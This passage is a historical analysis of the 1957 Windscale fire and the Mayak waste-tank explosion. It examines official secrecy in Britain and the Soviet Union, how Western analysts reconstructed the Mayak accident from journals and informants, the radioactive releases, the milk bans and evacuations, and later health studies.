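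Neither of them named the source. Fragments of irradiated fuel, like those surveyors found around the site in 1955, are a plausible source because they contain strontium-90. When Mills told the Lords in November 1957 that strontium levels had risen, though less than iodine levels, he didn't mention the earlier release, so his listeners would naturally have attributed all of the increase to the fire.

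Lord Hailsham, the minister responsible for this area in 1957, accused Hatch of misleading the House, since the authorities could not have destroyed so much milk without the fullest publicity. His argument held for the iodine in October, but it did not answer a question about strontium earlier in the year. Hatch replied that ministers had wanted to prevent a public outcry against nuclear energy and had blocked Hailsham's own proposal for a Lords debate on radioactivity in the environment. He quoted a note by Rab Butler, then home secretary: "we certainly don't want such a debate in the Commons". Hooper suspected that Hatch was relying more on an article in *The Observer* than on the official papers, but she did not dispute the quotation. Files released in January 1989 generally date from 1958, so the note is probably evidence of what ministers wanted in the year after the fire and only weak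 evidence about the original decision to keep quiet.

### The release of the full report

The papers on the fire became public at the start of January 1988 under the rule that opened most government records after thirty years. Lorna Arnold, the Authority's historian, had persuaded the government to release them together because she feared that releasing them gradually would cause more misunderstanding. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, told MPs that departments had withheld "a limited number" (Hansard, 1988), and three days later she declined to list them (Hansard, 1988).

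Cecil Parkinson, the energy secretary, maintained in Hansard (1988) that the released files contained nothing new about the causes or effects of the fire, and that none of the closed papers dealt with either. He counted four White Papers within a year of the accident and some 70 published reports altogether. He had a point about the polonium, given the articles of 1958. But his claim covered only causes and effects, and the new information in the files was about the government's conduct. The files showed that Macmillan had ordered a rewrite, and they let readers compare the rewritten version with the original.

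### Whether it was a cover-up

After the fire, people could read about the milk ban within four days, and Parliament had a published account, including the primary cause, within a month. Stonehaven found a weak point in this White Paper but still praised it as frank and free of "whitewashing". The government did conceal the full criticism of the Authority, the part that bomb materials might have played, and the polonium, but these omissions are too narrow to call its handling of the fire a "cover-up". The word fits the strontium release better, because the government gave no comparable account of it at the time, although estimates of its scale rest largely on Hatch's figures.

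There is a reasonable defense of this secrecy. Britain did not want the Soviet Union to learn what its piles were making or in what quantities. Its ministers believed American cooperation would greatly strengthen the country's defenses, and Congress could still refuse it. They may have thought a delay in publishing the details of bad management at one plant mattered little by comparison, particularly since the White Paper already gave the outline.

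Secrecy about weapons explains only part of what Macmillan withheld. He could have removed the passages on lithium-magnesium cartridges and published the criticism of staffing and instructions without revealing anything about bombs to a Soviet reader. The Authority, which had more nuclear secrets to protect than anyone else in Britain, wanted him to publish the report in full. Macmillan kept it even from Christopher Hinton, who had built Windscale and now ran the electricity industry. Hinton already knew how the piles worked, and he had an unusually good reason to read about what went wrong because he was about to become responsible for a series of new reactors.

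The American reason also expired, since it could justify keeping the report from Congress only until August 1958, when the agreement took effect. The report stayed closed for another 29 years. Fleck's final technical report, however, came out as a White Paper on 3 July 1958, the day of the signing in Washington (Hansard, 1958). It recommended better instruments and other changes before anyone annealed Pile No. 2 again. British engineers therefore had much of the technical information within nine months of the accident, and the secrecy harmed their work less than it harmed the operators' reputations and the independent review of the public's health.

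## How the Mayak explosion was hidden and pieced together

The Soviet government published nothing about the Mayak explosion for almost 32 years, whereas British ministers published an outline of the Windscale accident but withheld parts of the story. Meanwhile, outsiders tried to work out what had happened at Mayak from newspaper rumors, travelers' memories and research papers on the biology of lakes. Some came close, but one detailed study concluded that there had probably been no major accident.

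### Concealment in the Urals

Neither the plant nor its town appeared on public maps, which helped the authorities keep the accident secret, but the explosion itself was harder to hide. Rabl (2012), in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957*, describes how residents saw bluish-violet colors in the sky late that afternoon and the regional press speculated about polar lights unusually far south. A newspaper in Chelyabinsk, the provincial capital, ran an article about the aurora on 6 October. In 1976 an informant told the CIA that this had been a flimsy attempt to explain the glow, according to a report in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*. The newspaper's editors may not have known the real cause themselves.

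Within days, officials ordered peasants to slaughter their livestock, bury their crops and plow up their fields. They then emptied and demolished more than 20 villages, and Rabl writes that they gave no official explanation. Another CIA informant reported in February 1961 that the authorities burned contaminated villages and moved the people into new ones with only the clothes they were wearing. At the market in Chelyabinsk, health inspectors checked the peasants' produce in a small house by the entrance.

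Many people in the region therefore knew that something had gone wrong at the plant. The 1961 informant reported that employees of a building research institute discussed it openly. But residents had no measurements, so they could not tell which fields, lakes or milk were dangerous, or for how long. In 1968 the government declared part of the contaminated land a nature reserve, which let officials keep people out without mentioning an accident.

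Soviet officials also denied knowledge of the accident to foreigners. In 1978 an American delegation on reactor safety asked about it several times and showed its hosts an article from *The New York Times*. The hosts answered that they knew nothing of such incidents and that their agencies dealt only with peaceful power plants. The claim about their agencies may well have been true, since a different ministry ran Mayak.

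### The first press reports

In April 1958 the Danish newspaper *Berlingske Tidende* reported a "catastrophic accident" during Soviet nuclear weapons tests. *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982) reproduces *The New York Times* version of the report. The Danish paper got its information from Moscow through diplomatic channels. It said that fallout had risen to the danger point over the Soviet Union and many neighboring states, and that this was probably why Moscow had stopped testing the month before.

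The paper correctly reported a serious accident with fallout but got nearly everything else wrong. It argued from the coincidence that the Soviet Union had announced a halt to testing just as rumors of an accident reached Western diplomats. In 1959 an Austrian newspaper came closer to the truth when it reported an accident at a Soviet atomic plant. A 1962 review of nuclear incidents listed an unconfirmed report of a major reactor accident. None of these reports gave a location that readers could check.

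### Medvedev's claim and Tumerman's drive

Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biochemist and geneticist living in exile in England, brought the accident to wide attention in November 1976 with an article in *New Scientist*. He wrote that nuclear waste buried in the Urals had overheated and erupted like a volcano, that hundreds of people had died, and that the fallout probably covered more than a thousand square miles.

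An American energy official who summarized the claim in February 1977 placed the burial ground near the town of Blagoveshchensk, and objected that his agency knew of no atomic installations there. CIA photo analysts had already searched the area around the town in December 1976 and found no burial site. They had searched west of the Urals, but Mayak lies to the east, so the mistaken place name made a largely correct report look false.

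In a 1979 review in *Science*, quoted in *Soviet nuclear disasters*, other scientists called a steam explosion in a waste tank "most improbable".

A witness soon supported Medvedev. Lev Tumerman, a scientist who had emigrated to Israel in 1972, wrote to *The Jerusalem Post* about a drive between Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk, the next large city to the north. About 100 kilometers from Sverdlovsk, a sign warned drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometers. On both sides of the road he saw no people, herds or cultivated fields, only the chimneys of destroyed houses. Soran and Stillman date the drive to 1960, while *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, 1979) dates it to 1961.

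In his replies to Soran and Stillman, Tumerman separated what he had seen from what he had heard. He had seen at least 100 to 150 square kilometers where the authorities had razed the villages and forbidden farming, hunting and fishing. Many people in the region had told him that an explosion at a military nuclear plant near Kyshtym was responsible, and that perhaps hundreds had been killed or injured. Nobody he met knew what kind of explosion it was. His letters are strong evidence that a large area was evacuated, but only hearsay about the cause and the casualties.

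A CIA report of March 1977 contains nearly the same story, with the same distances, the same chimneys and a date of June 1961. The agency deleted the informant's name, but he was very probably Tumerman, in which case the report does not independently confirm his letters. The report differs from the letters on the important matter of the cause, as the informant had heard that the blast took place at a store of nuclear waste and resulted from negligence. If he was Tumerman, he gave inconsistent accounts of what people had told him about the cause.

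### What the ecology papers gave away

Medvedev found better evidence in Soviet scientific journals. Since the 1960s, Soviet biologists had been publishing studies of how radioactive substances moved through soil, lakes, plants and animals. The studies did not name the contaminated place or explain how it had become radioactive. Stanley Auerbach, an ecologist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, went through the same literature after Medvedev wrote to the laboratory. By May 1979, his group had found at least 115 relevant papers in many journals. He described the group's findings that month at a public briefing; the NRC's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979) is the transcript.

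The papers described the land as experimentally contaminated or as having received a single treatment, so the first question was whether scientists could have contaminated it on purpose. Auerbach thought they had not, because the papers reported up to 3.4 millicuries (thousandths of a curie) of strontium-90 per square meter, far more than he could explain from his experience of field experiments. The biologists had also collected 21 deer. Deer range widely, and researchers would normally take only part of a population, so the contaminated area had to be large.

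The papers also listed the species and soils studied, so removing place names did little to hide the location from a reader who knew where the species lived. Auerbach's group compared these lists with maps of Soviet plants, animals and soils, and found only one region with the right combination of trees, lakes and soils. It was in Chelyabinsk province, which one of the papers had nevertheless mentioned.

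Medvedev thought intelligence agencies were poor at this kind of reading because their preoccupation with secret information often kept them from using public information effectively (quoted in Patterson's 1979 review of his book *Nuclear Disaster in the Urals*).

### The lake

Medvedev based one of his inferences on a lake that the biologist Il'enko had studied. Il'enko reported about 0.2 microcuries (200,000 picocuries) of strontium-90 per liter of water. Auerbach recalled the American limit for drinking water as 100 picocuries per liter, which would make the lake's level about 2,000 times too high.

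The next step is to estimate the lake's size. The bodies of water described in the papers covered between 4.5 and about 20 square kilometers. Where a paper gives no area, the catch can provide a rough minimum, because biologists who kept taking large fish from a small pond would soon empty it.

Multiplying the lake's volume by the concentration gives the amount of strontium in the water. If the smallest of these lakes had an average depth of four meters, which is an assumption, the calculation is:

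4.5 km² × 4 m = 18 million cubic meters, or 18 billion liters

18 billion liters × 0.2 microcuries per liter = 3,600 curies

A lake of 20 square kilometers and the same depth would hold 16,000 curies in its water, with more in the mud in both cases. No biologist would run an experiment by pouring thousands of curies of a substance that collects in bone into a natural lake. Only a plant that handled used reactor fuel could have supplied so much.

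This shows that the source was industrial, but not that there was an accident. A plant could also have drained waste into the lake for years, which Auerbach's group considered possible. The evidence for an accident came from the land. Deer were contaminated far from any discharge pipe, and the researchers themselves wrote of a single treatment.

According to Auerbach, Medvedev then made a serious mistake by assuming that the lake had no outlet and had collected the strontium from all the land that drained into it. He estimated that the lake held a billion curies. Auerbach's group replied that the lake did have an outlet, that most of the strontium on the land would not have reached the water even in ten years, and that the Soviet Union had too few reactors in 1957 to produce that much. They estimated that the lake held between 100,000 and a million curies.

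Even their lower figure was probably too high. Strontium-90 accounted for about 2.7 percent of the activity in the Mayak tank, so the 2 million curies that spread beyond the site would have included only about 54,000 curies of it across all the lakes and land. A much smaller amount would explain Il'enko's measurement. Water four meters deep at 0.2 microcuries per liter contains 0.8 millicuries under each square meter. Fallout as heavy as the worst that the papers reported on land would have supplied four times that, enough to account for the strontium-90 in the mud as well. Medvedev had correctly identified an industrial disaster from the lake, although his total was nearly 2,000 times the strontium-90 in the whole tank.

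### Oak Ridge's isotopes

Auerbach's group learned more from the proportions of the radioactive substances than from their totals. Fission produces strontium-90 and cesium-137 with roughly equal activity, and they decay at similar rates, so the ratio stays near one for years. In the Soviet land studies, strontium exceeded cesium by more than 100 to 1. This counted against a reactor accident or a bomb, since either would have spread both. The cesium had apparently been removed before the release. The group suggested that it had evaporated during a hot stage of processing, or that the plant had extracted it to make radiation sources for preserving food.

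The group used cerium-144 to estimate the age of the material. This isotope decays quickly but was still dominant at the start of one lake study, so the fission products were probably one or two years old when they escaped. The group concluded that the most credible explanation was an accident in a chemical separation plant or a store of high-level waste. Its list of possible mechanisms included an explosion of nitrates with leftover solvent, an explosion of ammonium nitrate, and a buildup of hydrogen in a tank.

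Later evidence supports most of this. The waste in the tank had probably left the reactor about a year earlier, and its reported composition allows for almost no cesium. The group's list did not include the mixture of nitrate and acetate that exploded, but that mixture reacts much like nitrate and solvent. The group rejected Medvedev's account because it thought he was describing waste stored for many years. The waste was newer than that, as the group had concluded, but Medvedev was right that the material was waste.

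They were cautious about the size of the contaminated area, and at the briefing would say only that it was larger than 25 square kilometers. By July 1980, Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach (1980) were willing to write in *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* that an extensive zone of contamination "appears to have been confirmed".

Their work may not have been entirely independent of secret intelligence. A member of the commission asked Auerbach whether he had seen classified information about the accident. He said the question was very difficult to answer, but that such information had not altered what he was about to present. The strength of the argument from species and isotopes does not depend on his answer, because readers could check it against the published papers.

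### The case against a single explosion

Diane Soran and Danny Stillman of Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, wrote their report for the Department of Energy. They accepted that land east of Kyshtym was contaminated but blamed years of careless operation. They had little direct information about Mayak, so they reasoned from the assumption that it resembled Hanford.

In their reconstruction, leaking fuel contaminated the reactors' cooling water, which flowed through a holding pond into the Techa. The Techa carried about a thousandth as much water as the Columbia River at Hanford, so it diluted the waste far less. Fumes from the chemical plant's 150-meter chimney killed trees and grass for 15 to 20 kilometers around. The plant also put liquid waste in an open lake bed, and when the bed dried out, the wind spread the dust. The authorities burned the villages along the Techa to stop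 people from returning to a poisoned river. The explosions that people remembered could have been blasting for a reactor's foundations.

Much of this was correct, including the pollution of the Techa and the removal of people from its banks. The guess about an open waste pond was impressively close to Lake Karachay. Soran and Stillman even allowed that ammonium nitrate and solvent in a dried-up pond might have exploded.

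But their theory did not fit the isotopes. As they noted, a drying pond would have concentrated strontium and cesium together, so its dust should have contained both. They did not explain why the Soviet papers reported 100 times more strontium than cesium. The theory also fitted poorly with what Tumerman saw on his drive. Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk are about 200 kilometers apart, and a CIA informant had seen the warning signs at a Techa bridge near a farm about 50 kilometers north of Chelyabinsk. Tumerman's empty stretch began much farther north, where river contamination would not explain it.

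Soran and Stillman may also have misread an important piece of evidence. Informants described prisoners, called the "death squad", who dumped truckloads of sand over contaminated ground until the sand was more than a meter deep. They took this to be the covering of the dry lake bed in the 1960s, but it also closely resembles the cleanup around the exploded tank.

The department that commissioned the report was responsible for American nuclear waste, and Soran and Stillman wrote that Medvedev's claims bore heavily on the debate about how to dispose of it. This is a reason to read their conclusion critically, but it doesn't show that they slanted it. Reasoning from Hanford's practice would have led them to discount a chemical explosion in a tank even without any bias.

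### What the CIA knew

The CIA heard of an accident within eight months. On 23 May 1958 it recorded that Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world's fair had independently described an accidental atomic explosion in Chelyabinsk province that spring. The generally accepted version was that several score people had died.

A report of March 1959 described an accident at an atomic plant at Kasli, close to Mayak, in the winter of 1957. In Kamensk-Uralsky, a city to the north-east, the authorities had closed every shop selling milk, meat and other food. Fresh supplies arrived two days later, and people had to buy them from trucks and trains. A few leading citizens wore small radiation counters, which angered everyone who could not get one. In August 1959 another informant reported that the authorities were resettling people from contaminated areas. The February 1961 report added that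 an explosion had wrecked part of the plant at Kyshtym in March 1958, but its source did not know whether the explosion was nuclear or chemical.

The CIA therefore knew by the end of 1959 that there had been a serious accident and that people had lost their homes. The released files do not support Rabl's stronger claim that by 1960 informants and aerial photographs had given the agency "a clear picture of what had happened". Their dates for the accident are wrong by months, and none of the reports from those years identifies a waste tank. In January 1977 the agency was still recording a suggestion that the empty land was the site of a 20-megaton bomb test on a model town full of goats and sheep. However, the agency released only 14 documents in November 1977, with deletions, and the 15 it withheld may be more precise.

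### Whether it kept quiet to protect the nuclear industry

The Critical Mass Energy Project, an American citizens' group, had requested those documents. The group charged, correctly, that the CIA had kept its knowledge secret for nearly 20 years, according to *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, a November 1977 report by the New Zealand news agency NZPA. Rabl writes that the agency wanted to protect the nuclear industry's image and prevent questions about Hanford, but cites no document that shows this motive.

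In its letter to the group, the CIA cited classification, the protection of intelligence sources and methods, and personal privacy as legal grounds for withholding documents. An agency with another motive could have cited the same grounds. But the concerns were real, since some informants might still have been living in the Soviet Union or had relatives there.

*The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a CIA memo to the agency's director, is the document closest to Rabl's claim. A panel of advisers had suggested publishing an unclassified account to correct exaggerated stories. The memo advised against it, warning that with Americans intensely debating reactor safety and waste storage, the CIA could "get caught in the middle of this one". The politics of nuclear power therefore influenced the advice, but the stated worry was trouble for the CIA. The memo dates from October 1978, almost a year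 after the main release, so it can't explain the silence of the first twenty years.

The same author called a massive explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event". If others at the CIA agreed, they could hardly have been hiding a tank explosion to protect American waste tanks, because they did not believe one had happened. They might still have wanted to avoid publicity for what the author called a reactor accident.

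The Department of Energy had a more obvious interest. In January 1978 its under secretary, Dale Myers, told a congressman that the department had known of the accident before the CIA released its reports. He said that nothing in the reports showed that waste was the cause, and that the department's own safety studies had been "unable to conceive of a credible accident" in which waste exploded. His claim about the reports was too strong, since the March 1977 report blamed a blast at a waste store, although only on hearsay. His claim about the safety studies was probably sincere, but it was a poor reason to dismiss a report of something the studies might have missed.

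No released document from 1958 to 1976 shows an American official deciding to keep quiet for the industry's sake. The simpler explanation is that intelligence agencies keep informants' reports secret by default, and nobody forced this one to release them until 1977. The department's interest in reassuring the public is well documented for 1978, but attributing the same motive to officials in the 1950s is conjecture.

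### The Soviet account of 1989

On 16 June 1989 the Soviet news agency Tass quoted Boris Nikipelov, a deputy head of the ministry that ran Mayak, as acknowledging the accident. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* reports that a chemical explosion in a waste tank near Kasli in September 1957 released 2 million curies and left a trail 105 kilometers long and 8 to 9 kilometers wide. It also reports that the authorities evacuated more than 10,000 people, that there were no casualties, and that by 1978 farming and other work had resumed on 80 percent of the land.

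| Account | Date of the accident | Cause | Contaminated area |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Berlingske Tidende*, 1958 | Early 1958 | Weapons test | The Soviet Union and many neighbors |
| CIA informants, 1958–61 | Winter 1957 to spring 1958 | Explosion of unknown kind | Large areas north of Chelyabinsk |
| Medvedev, 1976–79 | 1957 or 1958 | Overheated buried waste | Probably over 2,600 km² |
| Tumerman's letters | Not given | Explosion of unknown kind at a military plant | At least 100 to 150 km² |
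| Trabalka and colleagues, 1979–80 | Winter of 1957–58 | Accident with fairly fresh waste | More than 25 km² |
| Soran and Stillman, 1982 | No single date | Years of careless discharges | The Techa valley and scattered patches |
| Nikipelov, 1989 | September 1957 | Chemical explosion in a waste tank | About 840 to 945 km² |

Medvedev and the Oak Ridge group came closest to identifying the cause, and both worked mainly from publicly available journals. Estimates of the contaminated area are harder to compare because each depends on how much radioactivity counts as contamination. With a lower threshold than Nikipelov's, the trace is nearly three times as long, and Medvedev's estimate of a thousand square miles looks small.

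The Soviet statement was incomplete too. Its figure for the release left out everything that fell on the site. Tass described the evacuation as urgent, although it took 22 months. The statement did not name the substances that had escaped, so foreign scientists could not use it to check Oak Ridge's finding about cesium. Tass gave no evidence for its claim that nobody had been hurt, and none of the outside accounts had produced names or records to support their death tolls.

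Tass explained the long silence by saying that the accident had happened at a military plant. That was a plausible reason in 1957, when the plant's location and output were valuable secrets. By November 1977, however, the New Zealand press had reported an accident near Kyshtym that left an empty zone of ruined houses. The people who had lived there waited another eleven and a half years for their government to acknowledge the accident.

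## Fallout measurements and health studies

In 1957 a British medical committee thought it very unlikely that the Windscale fire had harmed anyone, and in 1989 the Soviet government said that the Mayak explosion had caused no casualties. To check such claims, researchers have to estimate the radioactive material that escaped, work out the doses people received, and look for disease among them. They did much of this work decades after both accidents.

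### What escaped

The table gives the main substances in terabecquerels (a terabecquerel is a thousandth of a petabecquerel). The Mayak figures cover only the 74 petabecquerels that left the site, and they count each substance together with its short-lived decay product.

| Accident | Substance | Half-life | Estimated release (terabecquerels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale | Xenon-133 | 5 days | 12,000 |
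| Windscale | Iodine-131 | 8 days | 740, revised in 2007 to 1,800 |
| Windscale | Cesium-137 | 30 years | 22 |
| Windscale | Polonium-210 | 138 days | 8.8 |
| Mayak | Cerium-144 | 285 days | 48,800 |
| Mayak | Zirconium-95 | 64 days | 18,400 |
| Mayak | Strontium-90 | 28.8 years | 4,000 |
| Mayak | Ruthenium-106 | About a year | 2,700 |
| Mayak | Cesium-137 | 30 years | 30, or 260 in a later list |

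The instruments on the Windscale pile recorded little about what went up the chimney. Garland and Wakeford (2007), in *Atmospheric emissions from the Windscale accident of October 1957*, therefore estimated the release from environmental contamination and a new analysis of the weather. Some of the best evidence came from stations across Europe that were already filtering air to monitor pollution. Harwell measured the iodine, cesium and polonium on many of their filters, as *Measurements of the radioactivity of the cloud from the accident at Windscale* records. Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007) summarized the reassessment as a doubling of the release. The cesium and polonium figures in the table are older, so they are probably too low.

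The radionuclide list for Mayak that the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority published in 2007 closely matches a more recent one except on cesium. The more recent list puts cesium at 0.35 percent of the activity, about nine times the earlier figure. It implies that strontium-90 was only about 15 times as abundant as cesium-137, whereas the earlier list implies a ratio of about 130. The Oak Ridge group found a ratio of more than 100 to 1 in the Soviet ecology papers, which favors the earlier list, and the later one may contain a misplaced decimal point. Cesium was scarce by either figure, so accounts that describe the trace as contaminated mainly with strontium and cesium are wrong about the cesium.

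The older estimate of Windscale's iodine-131 release, 740 terabecquerels (20,000 curies), is easy to confuse with the 740 petabecquerels (20 million curies) in the Mayak tank. The totals are also a poor way to compare the accidents, because the materials behaved differently. Iodine-131 collects in the thyroid gland and decays almost completely within three months. The year-old Mayak waste had none left, but its strontium contaminated fields for decades. Officials in Cumberland had to decide quickly about milk, while those in the Urals had to decide quickly about the nearest villages and then make decisions about land for years afterward.

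### What the Windscale filters caught

Cockcroft's filters are usually credited with trapping about 95 percent of the radioactive dust. If that figure is right, removing the filters, as Hinton had proposed, would have spread about twenty times as much dust over the countryside. This would have mattered most for substances that travel mainly as particles, such as strontium and plutonium.

Filters made to stop particles do much less against gases, and xenon passes straight through. According to *Airborne Radioiodine*, a 2026 review of the forms that radioactive iodine takes in air, the burning uranium gave off iodine as a vapor, possibly with some in organic compounds such as methyl iodide. Some of the vapor would have stuck to dust on the way up, but a great deal escaped. The filters therefore spared the district a longer-lasting contamination problem but did not prevent the milk ban. Nuclear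 Engineering International describes two main releases, the first blowing north-east on 10 October and the second south-east over England and on to western Europe.

### Milk in Cumberland

Britain had no limit for iodine-131 in milk when the fire broke out. On 12 October officials set one within hours, choosing 3,700 becquerels per liter to keep the dose to a child's thyroid below 200 milligrays. The gray measures the energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue, and for the radiation from iodine, one gray to an organ equals one sievert.

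The first milk ban covered 17 farms, all within about two miles of the plant, according to EBSCO. As surveyors found contaminated milk farther away, officials extended the ban to some 500 square kilometers. It lasted about six weeks in the worst area, a coastal strip running about 20 kilometers south-east from the plant. McNally, Wakeford and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*, report that farmers and dairies poured away about three million liters, while trucks brought in clean milk. Milk from the most contaminated places contained at least about five times the limit.

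Thyroid measurements show that the milk ban worked well but not perfectly. Surveyors checked 125 people downwind, including 29 children. Typical doses were a few milligrays for adults and a few tens of milligrays for children, but one child had received 160. A child who had stopped drinking local milk at once could hardly have reached that level. Later calculations suggest that unmeasured children could have received up to 360 milligrays. Among 113 people living farther away, 107 had no measurable dose and the highest was 12 milligrays. A fully effective ban would have halved the total thyroid dose to people within 50 kilometers, according to a later estimate.

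The authorities did nothing to clean up the land afterward, according to *Scientific justifications for the political decision-making on environmental remediation*. That was reasonable, given how quickly radioactive iodine decays.

### Villages in the Urals

Plant specialists at Mayak also took measurements early, recording radiation levels along 105 kilometers of the cloud's path on the night of the explosion. On 2 October officials approved an emergency program that included evacuating the nearest villages and checking food. But the first villagers did not leave until a week or more after the explosion, and most of the others did not leave until the following summer or later.

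| Villages | People | Days until they left | Average dose (millisieverts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berdyanish, Satlykovo and Galikayevo | 969 | 7–17 | 520 |
| Kirpichiki | 160 | 7–14 | 5 |
| Russkaya Karabolka | 458 | 250 | 440 |
| Alabuga, Yugo-Konevo, Gorny, Igish and Troshkovo | 3,307 | 250–255 | 120 |
| Seven others | 1,687 | 330 | 40 |
| Five others | 2,068 | 670 | 40–42 |

These villages had about 8,600 inhabitants, fewer than the 10,700 evacuees usually given, so the population figures are rough, but the differences between villages are clear. People in the three closest villages received over half a sievert on average, even though they left first. Much of that dose came from gamma radiation from the ground and accumulated day by day, so leaving within two days would probably have avoided a large part of it.

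Evacuating the last villages did little good because most of the short-lived substances had decayed by then and the inhabitants had already received nearly all of the dose they would ever get. Scientists who later reviewed the program judged that these late removals could not be justified as radiation protection and had only made living conditions sharply worse. The authorities had set the threshold for removal at 74,000 becquerels of strontium-90 per square meter, so they moved people based on soil contamination, with little regard for how much dose a move could still prevent.

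Food controls were also slow. In the autumn of 1957 bread was the main contaminated food, because the harvest lay in the open or in poorly covered stores. Inspectors had no limits to apply until 7 May 1958, more than seven months after the explosion, and before the accident only one laboratory in the two nearest provinces, the one at Mayak, could measure radioactivity in food. Over two years, inspectors confiscated the equivalent of 2 to 3 percent of one year's production by households in the trace. The British limit for iodine in milk was almost seven months older than the Soviet strontium limit, which the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority calls the first limit in history on radioactivity in food. The Soviet limit may still have been the first for strontium.

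Secrecy was only one reason for the delays. Officials also had to find housing for the evacuees, and surveyors did not finish the first contamination map until 25 January 1958. But secrecy clearly undermined the 700-square-kilometer closed zone that the authorities set up early in 1958. Police guarded it, but villagers kept using parts of it for grazing and hay because they were short of clean pasture and nobody had officially told them that the land was contaminated.

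### Projecting deaths from doses

The best-known death toll for Windscale, about 100, is a calculation. Nobody has identified these deaths. The method starts with the collective dose, which is the sum of everybody's individual doses. For Windscale the usual figure is about 2,000 person-sieverts. Multiplying this by the average risk of a fatal cancer per sievert, which radiation protection bodies put at about 5 percent, gives:

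2,000 person-sieverts × 0.05 deaths per person-sievert = 100 deaths

The collective dose is at least plausible. McNally and colleagues cite a collective thyroid dose across Europe of 26,000 person-grays. Radiation protection bodies convert an organ dose into a dose to the whole person by multiplying it by a weighting factor, currently 0.04 for the thyroid. The thyroid alone therefore accounts for about 1,040 person-sieverts, which leaves roughly half of the total for the rest of the body, including lungs that inhaled polonium.

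A British estimate in 1983 put the Windscale death toll at 33. A government report in 1988 raised it to 100, with about 90 non-fatal cancers and 10 hereditary defects. If both assumed a collective dose of 2,000 person-sieverts, the 1983 figure implies a risk of 1.65 percent per sievert, and the toll tripled because scientists had raised their estimate of the risk, not because they had found more fallout. According to Physics Today, the larger release calculated in 2007 would add several dozen cancers.

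No health study could confirm or refute an estimate of 100 deaths. A collective dose of 2,000 person-sieverts, spread over the roughly 50 million people in Britain at the time, is 0.04 millisieverts each, about what a person receives from natural sources in a week. A hundred deaths over 40 or 50 years is about two a year, while around 150,000 people a year die of cancer in Britain, and chance alone can move that number by several hundred.

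The evacuated Urals villages had a similar collective dose, spread over far fewer people. Multiplying the doses in the table by the populations gives about 1,250 person-sieverts, or some 60 projected cancer deaths among 8,600 people. Perhaps 1,400 of those people would have died of cancer anyway, give or take about 37 by chance. A simple count of cancer deaths might miss the extra 60, but a study comparing people with high and low doses would have a reasonable chance of detecting them.

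The projection assumes that risk is proportional to dose down to the smallest doses. McNally and colleagues object that protection bodies chose their risk figures to be cautious, and that multiplying them by millions of tiny doses produces spurious estimates. They are right that the figure of 100 is not a measurement. But the objection doesn't establish that the number was zero, since the effect of a 0.04-millisievert dose is too small to observe directly.

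### Windscale's firefighters and Cumbria's children

*Mortality and cancer registration experience of the Sellafield workers* (McGeoghegan, Whaley and colleagues, 2010) followed 470 men who had fought the Windscale fire or cleaned up after it. By 2007, significantly more of them had died of circulatory disease than expected, but the study did not establish a significant long-term effect of their work at the fire. Heart disease rates vary greatly with region, smoking and class, so an excess of such deaths is weak evidence about the effects of radiation.

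A group of 470 is also very small. If about 100 of the men eventually died of cancer, chance could add or remove 20. Radiation would have to raise their cancer deaths by about a fifth to be distinguishable from chance. Among survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, cancer rates rose by about 47 percent per sievert. At that rate, an increase of a fifth would require an average dose of around 0.4 sieverts. The study can rule out a very large increase in cancer deaths among the firefighters, but it would probably miss a few extra deaths.

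Children who drank contaminated milk ran the greatest risk of thyroid cancer. Around 1990, the radiation scientist Roger Clarke tentatively calculated that the iodine might eventually cause 60 thyroid cancers in Europe, eight of them among people living within 50 kilometers of the plant. Later risk figures raise the local estimate from eight to ten or eleven.

McNally and colleagues looked for these cancers among 56,086 people born between 1950 and 1958 in Cumbria, the modern county that includes Windscale. They used survey maps from the 1950s to divide the county into three areas by iodine contamination, then searched British cancer registers for 1981 to 2020. They found no cases among 643 people in the most contaminated area, five among 4,066 in the intermediate area, and 80 among 51,377 in the rest of the county.

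The rate in the two contaminated areas together was 0.68 times the rate elsewhere, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 1.56. The range is wide because there were only five cases. In the most contaminated area, the ordinary rate would have produced only one case, so finding none means little. But the upper end of the range makes it unlikely that the fire raised the risk by much more than half.

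Given this result, Clarke's projection was probably too high. At the ordinary rate, the two contaminated areas would have had about seven cases. If half of Clarke's eight extra cancers had also occurred in this group during these years, there would have been about eleven, and the chance of seeing five or fewer would be about 3 percent. This is not conclusive, because some of the eight could have been older in 1957, lived in the less contaminated area or fallen ill before 1981, although McNally and colleagues found very few early cases in other records. They also found that among people born from 1959 to 1980, after the iodine had gone, the rate in the contaminated areas was 1.27 times the rate elsewhere (0.77 to 2.00), so there was no sign that these areas had unusually low thyroid cancer rates for some other reason.

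Children born from 1950 to 2006 in Seascale, a village three kilometers south of the plant, had high rates of childhood leukemia and lymphoma. Writers sometimes connect this cluster with the fire, but rates in the rest of Cumbria were below the national average, which is hard to explain if fallout from the fire was responsible. The village was also exposed to routine discharges from the plant. McNally and colleagues give a thyroid dose from the fire of about 25 milligrays for a young Seascale child who did not drink local milk. Routine discharges gave children born there in the 1950s about as much over 25 years.

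### The Urals cohort

Doctors from Mayak's hospital examined the people of the three closest villages in the first days and weeks after the accident. They found lower counts of white blood cells and platelets than in unexposed people, which fits doses of around half a sievert, but no acute radiation sickness. Examinations of another 2,055 people from the trace within ten months gave the same result, and blood counts returned to normal within three to five years. Some farm animals near the plant developed acute radiation sickness after 9 to 12 days and died, presumably because they had been outdoors eating contaminated grass.

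The main long-term study comes from the Urals Research Center for Radiation Medicine in Chelyabinsk. Its first analysis, of 14,589 people over 30 years, found more deaths from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and lymph) than in nearby unexposed villages. But people with higher doses did not die of solid cancers significantly more often than people with lower doses, so the difference between villages could have had another cause.

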